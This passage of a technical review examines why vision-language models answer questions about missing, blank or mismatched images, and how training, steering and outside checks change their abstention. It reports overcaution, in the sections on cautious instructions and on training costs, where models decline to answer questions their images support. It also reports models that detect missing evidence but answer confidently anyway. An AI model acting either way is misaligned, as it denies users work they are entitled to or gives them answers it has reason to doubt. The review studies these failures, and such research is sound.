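Wang et al. and Miah et al. both tested models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows the share of mismatches that each model answered or failed to point out. For the 14-model comparison, it uses the largest Qwen model and the newest Llama model.

| Test | Claude | GPT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part, no hint | 65.0% (3.5 Sonnet) | 91.2% (4o) | 84.7% (3.2-Vision) | 99.0% (Qwen2-VL) |
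| Four images, bare prompt | 76.4% (Opus 4.8) | 96.8% (5.4) | 95.1% (4 Scout) | 98.1% (2.5-VL-72B) |
| Four images, structured prompt | 15.3% (Opus 4.8) | 23.6% (5.4) | 36.7% (4 Scout) | 13.2% (2.5-VL-72B) |

The families rank in the same order on both tests without a hint, with Claude first, then Llama, GPT and Qwen, but the order of the last three is fragile. In the second row, only three points separate them, and replacing Llama-4-Scout with the older Llama-3.2-11B-Vision would move Llama to last place with 99.6%. Claude's lead is large in both rows and holds whichever versions of the other families are used.

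However, not every Claude model declines readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined to answer the unanswerable university-level questions that Madhusudhan and colleagues gave it with a standard prompt. It and Claude Opus 4.5 were also among the models that described images Asadi and colleagues had never sent.

Qwen goes from last place to first once the prompt asks for a check. The change from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL can't explain this, because the same Qwen2.5-VL-72B is last in the second row and first in the third. A ranking of families therefore has to include the prompt used, because a different prompt may reverse it.

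The strength of a model's reaction to such a prompt seems more stable across studies than its rank. Qwen2.5-VL reacted strongly in all three studies that tried it. Besides the drop in the table, it declined far more often when Ahmed and colleagues told it to abstain when appropriate, and when Lawrence and colleagues told it to refuse if unsure about a bird. Google's Gemma 3 hardly reacted. Its abstention rate on the same bird photographs barely changed, and Gemma3-4B still accepted four fifths of the controls when Miah and colleagues told it to check each image first.

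## Why the rates differ

A model that reports lung consolidation in a photograph of a dog may have missed the mismatch, or detected it and answered anyway. It may also be able to point out a wrong image, but do so only when prompted to check the image or given the option to decline. To tell these cases apart, researchers vary the prompt, examine the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see how the reply changes.

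Two earlier results seem to have different causes. The models in Wang and Nalisnick's study seem not to have detected the ambiguity in the galaxy images, since their descriptions gave no sign of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems able to detect black frames but often doesn't report them unless the prompt invites it to. It usually described them as if they showed something, but recognised almost every one when the prompt told it to classify the image first.

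Miyai and colleagues more directly separated errors in reading the image from failures to decline. They put the correct answer in the prompt ("The answer is three"), listed options that did not include it, and added "None of the above". A model can solve this without using the image. GPT-4o succeeded on most types of question, so its failures on the real benchmark probably come from misreading images. LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often failed even when given the answer, which indicates a problem in how they process language.

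Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped where this diagnosis predicts it should. When the correct option was missing from the altered question, the share of pairs in which LLaVA-OneVision-7B both solved the normal question and declined the altered one rose from 4.5% to 37.9% with reasoning. GPT-4o's share rose only from 45.6% to 47.7%, and on unrelated images it fell from 65.2% to 57.2%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the experiment shows that the same failure can have different causes in different models.

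### What ordinary training rewards

A vision-language model learns by raising the probability it gives to the correct answers in its training data. The loss on each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues compare two ideal models under this loss. One uses the question and the image, and the other ignores the image and gives each answer the frequency it has for that question. Their first proposition states the difference in average loss:

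$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses image}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

Here $A$ is the answer, $Q$ is the question and $V$ is the image. $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is conditional mutual information, how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the training data ask about consolidation for 100 X-rays, of which 90 are clear, and the film always settles the matter. A model that reads the film perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by answering "no" with 90% probability, and its loss is

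$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33.$$

If half the films showed consolidation, ignoring them would add 0.69 to the model's training loss. If only one in 100 did, ignoring them would add 0.06. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the answer is mostly predictable from the question.

The equation has been proved for ideal models with unlimited data. As Ahmed and colleagues point out in their appendix, it does not show that training ever produces a model that ignores images. They conjecture that training pushes models toward ignoring images because the language part starts out heavily trained and leaves the vision part little to correct.

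Real models clearly use images. Ahmed and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions with and without the pictures. The pictures added 77 percentage points of accuracy on scanned documents but only about one point on a set of medical exam questions. Without the pictures, the models responded that they needed the image for an average of 43% of the document questions and 3% of the exam questions. This difference is not clear support for the theory, because the option letters may matter more than the information in the image. The exam questions were multiple choice, while the document questions were nearly all open-ended. Among questions of the same format, how much the image helped was almost unrelated to how often models answered without it, except for a small group of yes/no questions.

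The second proposition offers a different explanation, which is needed for models that read documents well but still describe a black frame. If every training image matches its question, the training loss does not depend on what the model does with a missing or wrong image. So two models could behave identically on all the training data, yet one could decline to diagnose the image of the dog while the other diagnosed it. This part follows directly from the definition of the loss.

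Ahmed and colleagues then assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images it would expect for the question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no usable image, and $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to each image, given the question. Suppose 70% of the expected films show consolidation and 30% are clear, and the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.95 for a film with consolidation and 0.05 for a clear one. For a black frame, it would then answer "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. People tend to collect noteworthy images, which could explain why the diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues collected tended to be alarming. But nobody has derived the averaging from how networks learn, and the equation would not explain why the same model describes a black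 frame under one prompt and flags it under another.

One experiment does show how much the training images matter. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B extra training on matching images alone, its mirage rate on the controls rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The original model sometimes flagged bad images, but after training on ordinary examples it almost never did. The answer format may be part of the reason. The training answers were typically about three tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the original model had reached a similar rate when told to answer directly.

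The theory alone can't explain why one family declines more than another, since developers broadly share this kind of loss. But it assumes that every image matches, and that assumption fails when a developer's data include unanswerable pictures, such as the blurred or badly aimed photographs that blind users have submitted with questions. Differences in how many such examples each developer used could produce large differences in abstention. This is an inference from the theory, and no one has measured it across families.

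### Signals that do not reach the reply

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether models detect missing evidence without mentioning it. It contains 1,404 pairs of test items built from short videos made with a physics simulator. In each pair, one item has a definite answer and the other, called the void, does not. In 202 voids, a wall hides the outcome. In 500, the video shows a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, and stops before the outcome. In the other 702, the video is intact but the question is faulty; for example, it asks about a ball of a colour that does not appear.

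In a void, the video still shows the right scene and lacks only the decisive part, so it is not quite a non-target control. But the design isolates that one change, and the simulator supplies the correct answers. A panel of three models judged the replies.

Pramono and colleagues gave 16 models an ordinary prompt that did not mention abstention and a guided prompt that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the four kinds of pair.

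| Model | Voids declined, ordinary prompt | Voids declined, guided prompt | False abstention, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 10% | 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% |

GPT-5 High went from declining one in ten voids to declining more than half, with hardly any extra false abstentions. A general increase in caution would have raised false abstentions too, so the model must already have been able to distinguish many voids from answerable items but had answered them anyway. Gemma's gain is less impressive because the model also began declining a quarter of the answerable items.

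The researchers then tested whether voids can be distinguished from answerable items using the hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B, the list of numbers that represents the input at each layer. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate the two. They trained it on one kind of pair and tested it on another, so that a probe that had only learned to detect a wall would fail. Across twelve such combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The average stayed about as high when they kept only the voids that the model had confidently answered. Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-Video-7B gave similar results, with a few combinations near 1 and one of LLaVA's near chance.

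These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each combination by looking at the test results. A probe also shows only that the information exists somewhere in the model. The model may not use it when it writes a reply.

Pramono and colleagues therefore changed the hidden state and watched the replies, a method known as steering. At layer $\ell$ they computed the average difference between voids and answerable items and scaled it to length one:

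$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{void}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{answerable}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{void}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{answerable}} \rVert}$$

They then added $10\,v_\ell$ to the hidden state for answerable items, and subtracted it for voids, at every step of the reply. They changed one layer in each model (20 in Qwen, 35 in Gemma and 28 in LLaVA). They again took the direction from one kind of pair and applied it to another. The table shows how often each model declined before and after the change.

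| Model | Prompt | Answerable items, pushed towards "void" | Voids, pushed away from "void" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Guided | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Ordinary | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Guided | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Ordinary | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Guided | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

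Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen answered almost everything, even with a strong push towards "void". When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the same push made it decline more than half the answerable items. The prompt made no difference in LLaVA, and Gemma fell between the two. This is the most direct evidence that the families differ in how the signal leads to a reply, though it comes from one small model per family.

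In Qwen, the rise in abstention depended on the direction of the push, which suggests it was not just the general disturbance that any large push might cause. Under the guided prompt, directions taken from the pairs with walls raised abstention on answerable items to 75%, but directions from the chaotic pairs raised it only to 15%. In LLaVA the two figures were 54% and 47%, so general disturbance could explain more of its response.

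GPT-5 Pro probably detects a missing outcome less reliably than a faulty question, but researchers outside OpenAI can't probe the model to check. In tests by Pramono and colleagues with the ordinary prompt, it declined 0.4% of the chaotic videos that stopped early but 23.8% of the faulty questions about the same scenes. If its only problem were a reluctance to decline, the two rates should have been similar. These results suggest that Pramono and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck is "not perceptual but *expressive*" is too strong.

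Evidence from real non-target controls is also mixed. Ahmed and colleagues probed six layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before it was trained to decline, and the best AUROC for separating matching images from controls was 0.83. This is well above chance, even though the model produced mirages on nearly half the controls. But SigLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image fits a text, reached 0.92 on the same images, and training Qwen to decline raised its best AUROC to 0.93. The original model therefore had a useful but incomplete signal. The 0.83 also pools all three kinds of control, and black frames may account for much of the separation.

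### Two kinds of mirage

According to *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the word "mirage" may cover two different failures. In the first, called textual bias, the model answers from the wording of the question and uses no visual information. In the second, called a spurious image, the model's internal state resembles that of a model looking at a picture, although the picture is not there. Textual bias resembles the image-ignoring model in Ahmed and colleagues' first proposition, and the spurious image resembles the averaging over expected images in their second.

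All the images in this study matched their questions, so Ben-Levi and colleagues had to infer when a reply did not depend on the picture. They asked each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image a mirage. If the model said without the image that it could not answer, they labelled the reply with the image genuine. This rule is rough because a model can read an X-ray properly and also happen to guess the same answer without seeing it.

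They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, then compared wordings that led to a mirage with wordings of the same question that led to a genuine reply, which kept the image and the meaning fixed. Linear probes trained on such pairs from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, where chance is 50%. On two sets of university-level and medical exam questions, the Qwen probes were right only 58% and 57% of the time.

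A simple classifier given only the words of the replies scored 59% on Qwen's radiology pairs and 55% on the university-level ones. The probe therefore detected something beyond wording in the radiology replies, but on the university-level questions it scored only three points higher than the classifier. Another type of probe reached up to 97% accuracy. It compares the model's activity with and without the image, and since the reply without the image also determined the label, part of that accuracy may result from how the labels were assigned.

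Ben-Levi and colleagues think the radiology mirages were easier to detect because nearly all of them were of one kind. To support this they measured how much the question text alone helps a model find the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{"What is the answer?"})$$

For Ovis, the question text on average made the right answer more likely on the university-level questions (1.20) and the medical exam questions (0.30), but less likely on the radiology questions (−0.41). The researchers infer that a model that answers the radiology questions anyway relies on a spurious image, since the text doesn't help it. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the questions behind the radiology mirages as needing the image, compared with 58% and 50% for the other two sets.

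If mirages are hard to detect because two kinds are mixed together, then separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should help. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried this, but the probes still scored only 58% to 61%. They respond that what a person could answer without the image is a poor guide to what a model could. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis based on correlations, and they did not test it by steering.

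If they are right, a family's rank could depend on which questions a tester chooses. A model that relies on wording would do badly on exam questions, and one prone to spurious images would do badly on short radiology questions. The study compares too few models to show this. It had to drop GLM-4.6-flash because that model rarely stated that it needed an image, which left too few such replies to train a probe.

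### Cautious instructions

Models also differ in how often they make the opposite mistake, withholding an answer that the image supports. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three open models 2,000 ordinary questions from each of three benchmarks, all with matching images. They asked each question twice, once with a plain prompt and once with one that described the model as "safe and cautious" and told it to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible.

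On everyday photographs from VQA-v2, the cautious prompt raised abstention from 0% to 32% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0% to 13% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 7% to 44% for Phi-3-Vision. When asked where a bus was, Qwen answered "On the street" with the plain prompt and "Not visible" with the cautious one. A developer could produce differences this large between two products with a hidden system prompt alone.

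Some of the increase arises because Gupta and Chakraborty counted any reply with a phrase such as "not visible" as an abstention. One of the benchmarks, POPE, asks whether an object is in the picture. When Qwen replied "Not visible" to a question about a car, this counted as an abstention, although it could equally mean "no", which was its answer with the plain prompt. Qwen's 56% abstention rate on POPE is therefore probably too high.

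Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models extracted the answer from the image even when abstaining. As evidence, they heavily blurred each image and found that the score of the reply's first word changed for abstentions as well as answers. But the first word of an abstention is part of the refusal, so the change shows only that the image influenced the decision to decline. It doesn't show that the model had the answer ready.

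Steering provides better evidence. The researchers computed the average difference between the hidden states of abstentions and answers, then subtracted it from the model's hidden states as it replied to the cautious prompt. The table shows the effect on all replies to that prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
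| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34% → 39% | 44% → 33% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |

Qwen had withheld many correct answers on VQA-v2, since correct replies rose by 18 percentage points and wrong ones by five. On GQA, which tests reasoning about scenes, and on POPE, wrong replies rose by more than correct ones. Gupta and Chakraborty call the increase in errors modest, but on those two benchmarks the cautious prompt had held back at least as many errors as correct answers. (The published shares for Qwen on POPE after steering add up to 102%.)

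Changes to later layers had the largest effect in all three models. Abstentions and answers were easy to tell apart in Qwen's hidden states, harder in LLaVA's, and almost impossible in Phi's. As with the voids, models seem able to produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. Every image in this experiment supported an answer, so the results can't show whether the same caution would lead models to abstain when given the wrong image.

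### Reasoning training and scale

Developers train a model in several stages, and the later ones could change how often it abstains. The most detailed evidence on these stages comes from text tasks. *AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include maths problems with essential information removed, which are perhaps the closest text equivalent to a missing image.

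To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 24% in the reasoning versions, and it fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway.

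The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each training stage, which helps show how each stage affected abstention. Training on example replies and then on human preferences mostly increased abstention. But on questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply after training on example replies, possibly because few of the examples had missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, reduced abstention overall.

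The researchers suspect that the reward used in reasoning training discourages abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A developer could avoid this by including unanswerable problems in training and rewarding abstention on them, so reasoning training need not have the same effect on every model.

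A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), also finds that text-only reasoning models have an internal sign that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. On the physics videos, Pramono and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depended on the model family. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the voids when it reasoned first and 34% when it did not. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29%, while the standard version declined 38%. In about a quarter of the wrongly answered voids they examined from that reasoning version, the reasoning included doubts that the final answer left out. Reasoning therefore does not always reduce abstention, at least on images, and the difference may come from how each developer rewarded reasoning.

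In *AbstentionBench*, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Larger models did better in two image tests, but not consistently in a third. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL had a mirage rate of 45.0% with 7 billion parameters, 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion. On unrelated images, Miyai and colleagues found that InternVL2 got both questions of a pair right 15% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 28% with 8 billion and 43% with 40 billion. Part of that increase came from answering the solvable questions better. With Miah and colleagues' check-first prompt, the same Qwen models did not improve steadily with size, so scale may mainly affect whether a model mentions a problem unprompted.

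### Which explanations fit the family differences

Better vision only partly explains the differences in abstention rates. GPT-5 High was among the most accurate models on the answerable physics videos, yet it declined only a tenth of the void ones until the prompt included an invitation to decline. Model families also differed widely on Münch and colleagues' test about invented bacteria, which used no images.

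The underlying language model can't be the whole explanation either. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B both build on Qwen2-7B. On unrelated images, Miyai and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision got both questions of a pair right 2.5% of the time and Qwen2-VL 37.1%, although LLaVA-OneVision was slightly better on the ordinary questions. The gap must come from the vision component or the training on images. Training seems the likelier cause, because LLaVA-OneVision also hardly ever declined to answer when the options had nothing to do with the question, a mismatch that a model can detect without processing the image well.

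Miyai and colleagues attribute the advantage of closed models to refusal training, which OpenAI's published system cards describe. That is plausible, but the cards do not show how many training examples involved a wrong image. In the same results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got both questions right on 71.1% of the unrelated-image pairs, more than any of the five closed models, so the difference in rates evidently does not depend only on whether a developer publishes the weights.

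The best available explanation for the differences between model families is therefore the training after the initial stage, together with the instructions that a product adds. For Claude, GPT and Gemini, this is inferred from their replies and from experiments on open models, because their developers have not published the relevant data. A more direct test would repeat the Tülu comparison on a vision-language model, running the same non-target controls on a copy saved after each stage of training.

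## Changing abstention by training, steering and outside checks

Developers can make a model decline more often by training it, by altering its internal activity while it reads a prompt, or by adding a check outside the model. If one of these changes makes the model decline to find consolidation in the dog image, that suggests what the model lacked. Its replies to matching images show whether the change also made it perform worse on them.

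### Two stages of training

Ahmed and colleagues call their training method TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). Neither of its two stages changes the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into numbers.

The first stage trains only the projector, a small component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. For each question there are five candidate images: the matching image, an in-domain control, an out-of-domain control and the images of two other questions. If $c_0$ is the similarity between the question and the matching image, and $c_1$ to $c_4$ are the similarities for the other candidates, the loss is

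$$-\ln \frac{e^{c_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{c_k/0.2}}.$$

If the matching image scores 0.6 and the other four score 0.4 each, the loss is about 0.90, compared with 1.61 if all five score the same. This stage therefore trains the projector to tell the images apart, without using the answers.

The second stage trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the language model. Each of the 3,000 training questions appears with all four of its images. The target for the matching image is the ordinary answer. The target for the black frame is a sentence saying that the image is blank, and the target for either wrong image is a sentence saying that the image does not show what the question is about.

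The researchers trained ten open models with this recipe and repeated the training with different random seeds on three of them, which gave 15 trained versions. Training cut the mirage rate from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The hostile instruction to answer directly had doubled the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate, but it raised the trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

On MMStar, which was not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy barely changed, from 56.3% to 56.7%. In another test, the researchers used only the second stage and left a different one of the ten collections out of training each time. The mirage rate on the omitted collections averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after the full training on all ten. The models had evidently learned something that applies beyond the collections they were trained on. But both tests still used black frames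 and swapped images as controls, so neither shows how the models would treat a new kind of bad input, such as a half-loaded scan.

The first stage seems to contribute little. Used alone, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one run on the development questions, the mirage rate was 6.1% with the second stage alone and 6.0% with both stages, but false abstentions were more common with both (29.2% against 22.2%). On MMStar, both stages together did slightly better than the second alone (5.2% against 7.3%). The mathematical argument for the first stage concerns a different loss, and when Ahmed and colleagues trained with that loss, mirages stayed near their original level.

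### What the training costs

The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly declined to answer on 2.6% of the matching images. After training, the four runs declined on between 3.5% and 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The two InternVL3-8B runs varied even more. One had a mirage rate of 13.5% and declined on 6.2% of the matching images. The other had a mirage rate of 2.9%, the lowest of all 15 versions, but declined on 44.3%.

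Overall accuracy can obscure the harm from extra refusals. The four Qwen runs answered correctly on 45.7% to 52.6% of the matching images, compared with 47.0% for the original model. But training on the matching images alone raised accuracy by seven points on the development questions, probably in part because the model learned the expected answer format, and the extra refusals offset much of that gain.

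Engineers can adjust the threshold after training by applying a fixed increase or decrease to the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%. Ahmed and colleagues also used the adjustment to compare two runs at the same false abstention rate. The runs' mirage rates differed by 8.1 points before the adjustment and by at most 2.7 after it. So most of the difference in mirage rates came from how readily each run declined, which varied only because of the random seed.

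### Practice at refusing is not enough

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on different sets of examples to test the simplest explanation of these results, that the model's training had included no examples of refusing. The table shows the mirage rate for each kind of control and the share of matching images the model declined, measured on 500 development questions.

| Examples used in training | Blank | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Matching images declined |
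|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Matching and out-of-domain | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Matching and in-domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Matching, blank and randomly chosen wrong images | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| Matching images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

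For the last row, the researchers kept the matching images and added requests that no picture can answer, such as when it was taken or who is in it. Three quarters of the training examples used the same refusal sentence, yet the model's overall mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 77.3%. The model could recognise those requests from their wording, so it did not need to check the image. Training on LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about a matching image, did little better, with a rate of 73.9%. The training that worked paired unsuitable images with ordinary questions.

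Training on one kind of control also transferred unevenly to the other. Training on in-domain controls helped with out-of-domain ones, but the model still described most black frames. Training on out-of-domain controls made the model worse on in-domain ones.

Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully selected ones, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their results do not show that hard examples are necessary. However, a random draw from ten collections will pick the question's own collection about one time in ten. The random set may therefore have included a few hundred in-domain controls, and those may be enough.

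### Why in-domain controls stay hard

Averaged over the four Qwen runs, training cut the mirage rate from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank frames and from 23.7% to 3.5% on out-of-domain controls, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on in-domain controls. In-domain controls had the highest mirage rate in all 15 trained versions.

The shortcuts a model can use to recognize that a black frame or a dog doesn't match the task do not work on another patient's X-ray, which often shows the same finding. The model has to find a detail in the film that conflicts with the question, and the question may not mention any detail that could conflict. Some of these films may support an answer, in which case the model is right to give one.

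Ahmed and colleagues scored how similar each in-domain control was to the image it replaced. In one run of the second stage alone, the mirage rate was 6.0% for the least similar third and 35.9% for the most similar third. Within each collection, the gap was smaller, 14.8% against 20.0%, and could be due to chance. So the difficulty comes mainly from whole collections in which the images all look alike, especially the chest X-rays. Larger models did no better. After training, the overall mirage rate was 10.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 10.1% for the 72-billion one, compared with an average of 9.4% across the four 7B runs.

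### Turning up internal features

Training changes weights permanently. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, leave them alone and change the model's activity while it reads the prompt. The steering of Pramono and colleagues added one average direction to that activity. *Dr. No* instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 32,768 of them. The method has four steps:

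1. Build 25,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, each with an "Unanswerable" option. Of these, 5,000 have an answer. The other 20,000 have the wrong image, ask about an absent object, contain a false premise or lack the correct option.
2. Keep only the questions on which the unmodified model chose correctly.
3. Find the three features that are most active when the model abstains and the three that are most active when it answers.
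4. On a new prompt, add the directions of the abstention features to the layer's activity and subtract those of the answering features.

If $h$ is the layer's activity and $v_A$ and $v_C$ are the summed directions for abstaining and answering, the change is

$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is large only when the abstention features are already active on that prompt. The method therefore amplifies a signal the model already has, and it can do little when the model has not detected a problem.

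Hasanov and colleagues tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model with 7 billion parameters, using Miyai and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model both answered the original question correctly and declined the altered one. For the uncertainty thresholds, the researchers tried six measures of the model's confidence, and each column shows the result from the best one.

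| Method | Correct option missing | Options unrelated to the question | Image unrelated to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Abstention prompt | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Best uncertainty threshold | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Steering and abstention prompt | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

On unrelated images, the prompt raised correct abstentions from 78.1% to 97.1%, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%. Steering raised correct abstentions only to 84.6%, but accuracy fell by just 1.2 points. Steering did worst when the correct option was missing. In that case the image and the question match, so features that respond to a mismatch have little to detect, but the model's low confidence in every remaining option is a useful warning.

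Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improves on the abstention prompt for all three types, but in their results the prompt alone beats steering alone on two of them. On unrelated images, steering beat the best threshold by only 2.7 points, or about ten questions in a set of 356. The lead disappeared on a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, where steering scored 50.7% and the best threshold 55.9%.

They also tested steering on UNK-VQA, a set of everyday visual questions that includes unanswerable ones. Steering raised correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering with randomly chosen features barely changed the combined score, so the choice of features matters. Directions taken from the raw activity, without the dictionary, did nearly as well as the selected features (38.2 against 38.7), so the dictionary adds little.

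### Comparing image and question outside the model

An outside check works even with a model whose weights are secret. The detector that Miah and colleagues built, called TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), relies on a frozen copy of CLIP. It works as follows:

1. Screen out blank images using statistics of their grey values.
2. Pass the image through CLIP, which divides it into patches and processes them in 32 layers.
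3. At each layer, measure how similar every patch is to the text of the question, and average the ten highest similarities.
4. Summarise the 32 averages by their mean over the later half of the layers (late), the rise from the earlier half to the later half (gain), and their overall trend (slope).
5. Combine these with the similarity between the whole image and the question (final) into one score:

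$$\text{score} = 0.50\,\text{final} + 0.25\,\text{late} + 0.15\,\text{gain} + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

6. If the score is below a threshold, return a fixed refusal without running the vision-language model.

The idea is that CLIP gradually picks out the parts of a matching image that the question is about. In matching pairs from five of the collections, patch similarity rose from about 0.12 in the early layers to about 0.20 in the late ones, while in unrelated pairs it stayed between 0.12 and 0.14.

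By itself, the detector accepted 10% of the controls, or 7.5% of all inputs. It sorted 83.5% of the images correctly into related, unrelated and blank. The detector does not answer questions, so this figure is not answer accuracy. The subtraction used earlier for the structured prompt shows a high rate of false abstention. Of the 16.5% of images that the detector mislabelled, 7.5 points were accepted controls. Nearly all of the other 9 points must have been rejected matching images, because the detector rarely confused unrelated images with blank ones. It therefore rejected about a third of the matching images. At that rate, a hospital that sends 9,900 matching requests would receive more than 3,000 needless refusals.

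A larger version adds the vision-language model's own judgement of whether the image fits, and combines all the signals with a trained classifier. For Claude Opus 4.8, this cut the share of controls answered from 15.3% under the structured prompt to 8.3%. By the same calculation, it also raised rejections of matching images from at most 2.8% to about 20%. Miah and colleagues correctly report that the classifier improves both accuracy and mirage rate over the detector alone, but a hospital using Claude might reasonably prefer the prompt because it rejects fewer matching images.

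The score's AUROC also varied widely across collections, which the overall figures don't show. With in-domain controls, it was between 0.82 and 0.95 on seven collections, but 0.63 on one set of chest X-rays, 0.57 on pathology slides and no better than chance on the ReXVQA chest X-rays. The method itself causes these weak results, because a question such as "Is there consolidation in the left lung?" fits any frontal chest film equally well, and CLIP has no other information about which patient the question concerns.

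Following the similarity through all 32 layers may not be worth the effort. When Miah and colleagues replaced their score with just the final similarity from SigLIP, a newer network of the same type, the AUROC over all images rose from 0.880 to 0.908. They therefore do not claim that their detector achieves the best score on its own.

Ahmed and colleagues compared a SigLIP check with their training on one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both had a mirage rate of 6.0%, and the check had slightly fewer false abstentions (25.8% against 29.2%). But the trained model answered correctly on 45.4% of matching images, compared with 38.4% for the original model behind the check. An outside check can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. The check's results also depend on the model behind it, which responds to any control that gets through as it would without the check. At equal false abstention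 rates, training had clearly fewer mirages in nine of 13 comparisons across models, and the check had clearly fewer in one.

### Limiting how many correct answers are lost

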